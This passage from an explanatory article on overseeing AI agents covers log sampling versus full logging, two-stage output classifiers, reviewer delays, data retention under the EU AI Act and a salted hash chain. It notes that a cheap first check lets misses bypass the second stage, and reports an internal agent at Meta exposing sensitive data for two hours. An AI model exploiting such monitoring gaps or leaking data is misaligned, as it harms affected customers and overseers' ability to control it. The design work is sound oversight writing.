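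Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging at a useful level of detail instead of recording every step, and monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than, for example, one that summarises meetings. They point to network security, where companies record perhaps one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens, but poorly for accountability. If ten of the day's 10,000 payments are wrong, a sample of one in 1,000 would include a wrong payment about once in 100 days, and the company would have no record of the payments behind nearly all its losses. For payments, it makes more sense to store every run and save money by reading fewer of them.

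The other example supports this approach. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for forbidden content, at first increased the computation required by 23%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. The invoice system could similarly use a fixed rule to select payments with missing or old dates, and a language model to read only those payments. This method depends on the first check, because anything it misses never reaches the second.

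Human reviewers remain the slowest part of oversight. Srikumar and Nguyen note that a reviewer of a bank's agents may have to decide whether a decision was a defensible judgement or discrimination, which takes both banking knowledge and practice with alerts. Review also has to be prompt. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, so a cheap overnight review would have come too late.

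### Personal data in the logs

A complete log of the credit system contains customers' debts and addresses, and perhaps their illnesses if someone gave one as the reason for a late payment. Data protection law still applies to these records under the AI Act, so companies must have a reason to keep the data, limit it to what they need and control who can read it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention periods. The invoice system has no such baseline, so the company has to justify its own retention period.

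Sensitive data often ends up in logs, as the AgentLeak tests showed, but keeping less of it can make an investigation impossible. One compromise is to divide each record. The company could keep the trace identifier, the agent's name, the time, and the date of the supplier record for two years, and delete full messages after six months unless someone has reported a problem. Only a few investigators would have access to the messages.

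Deleting a message would break an ordinary hash chain, because nobody could recalculate the fingerprint of the missing entry. The company can avoid this by putting a fingerprint of the message into the chain instead of the message itself:

$$h_i = H\bigl(h_{i-1},\, H(c_i, r_i)\bigr)$$

Here $c_i$ is the message and $r_i$ is a long random number that the company stores beside it. Without the random number, anyone could recover the last four digits of an account by trying all 10,000 possibilities. After the six months, the company deletes $c_i$ and $r_i$ but keeps the inner fingerprint, so the rest of the chain still passes the check. An auditor can then see that the Checker received a message at that point, but can no longer find out whether it contained a date.
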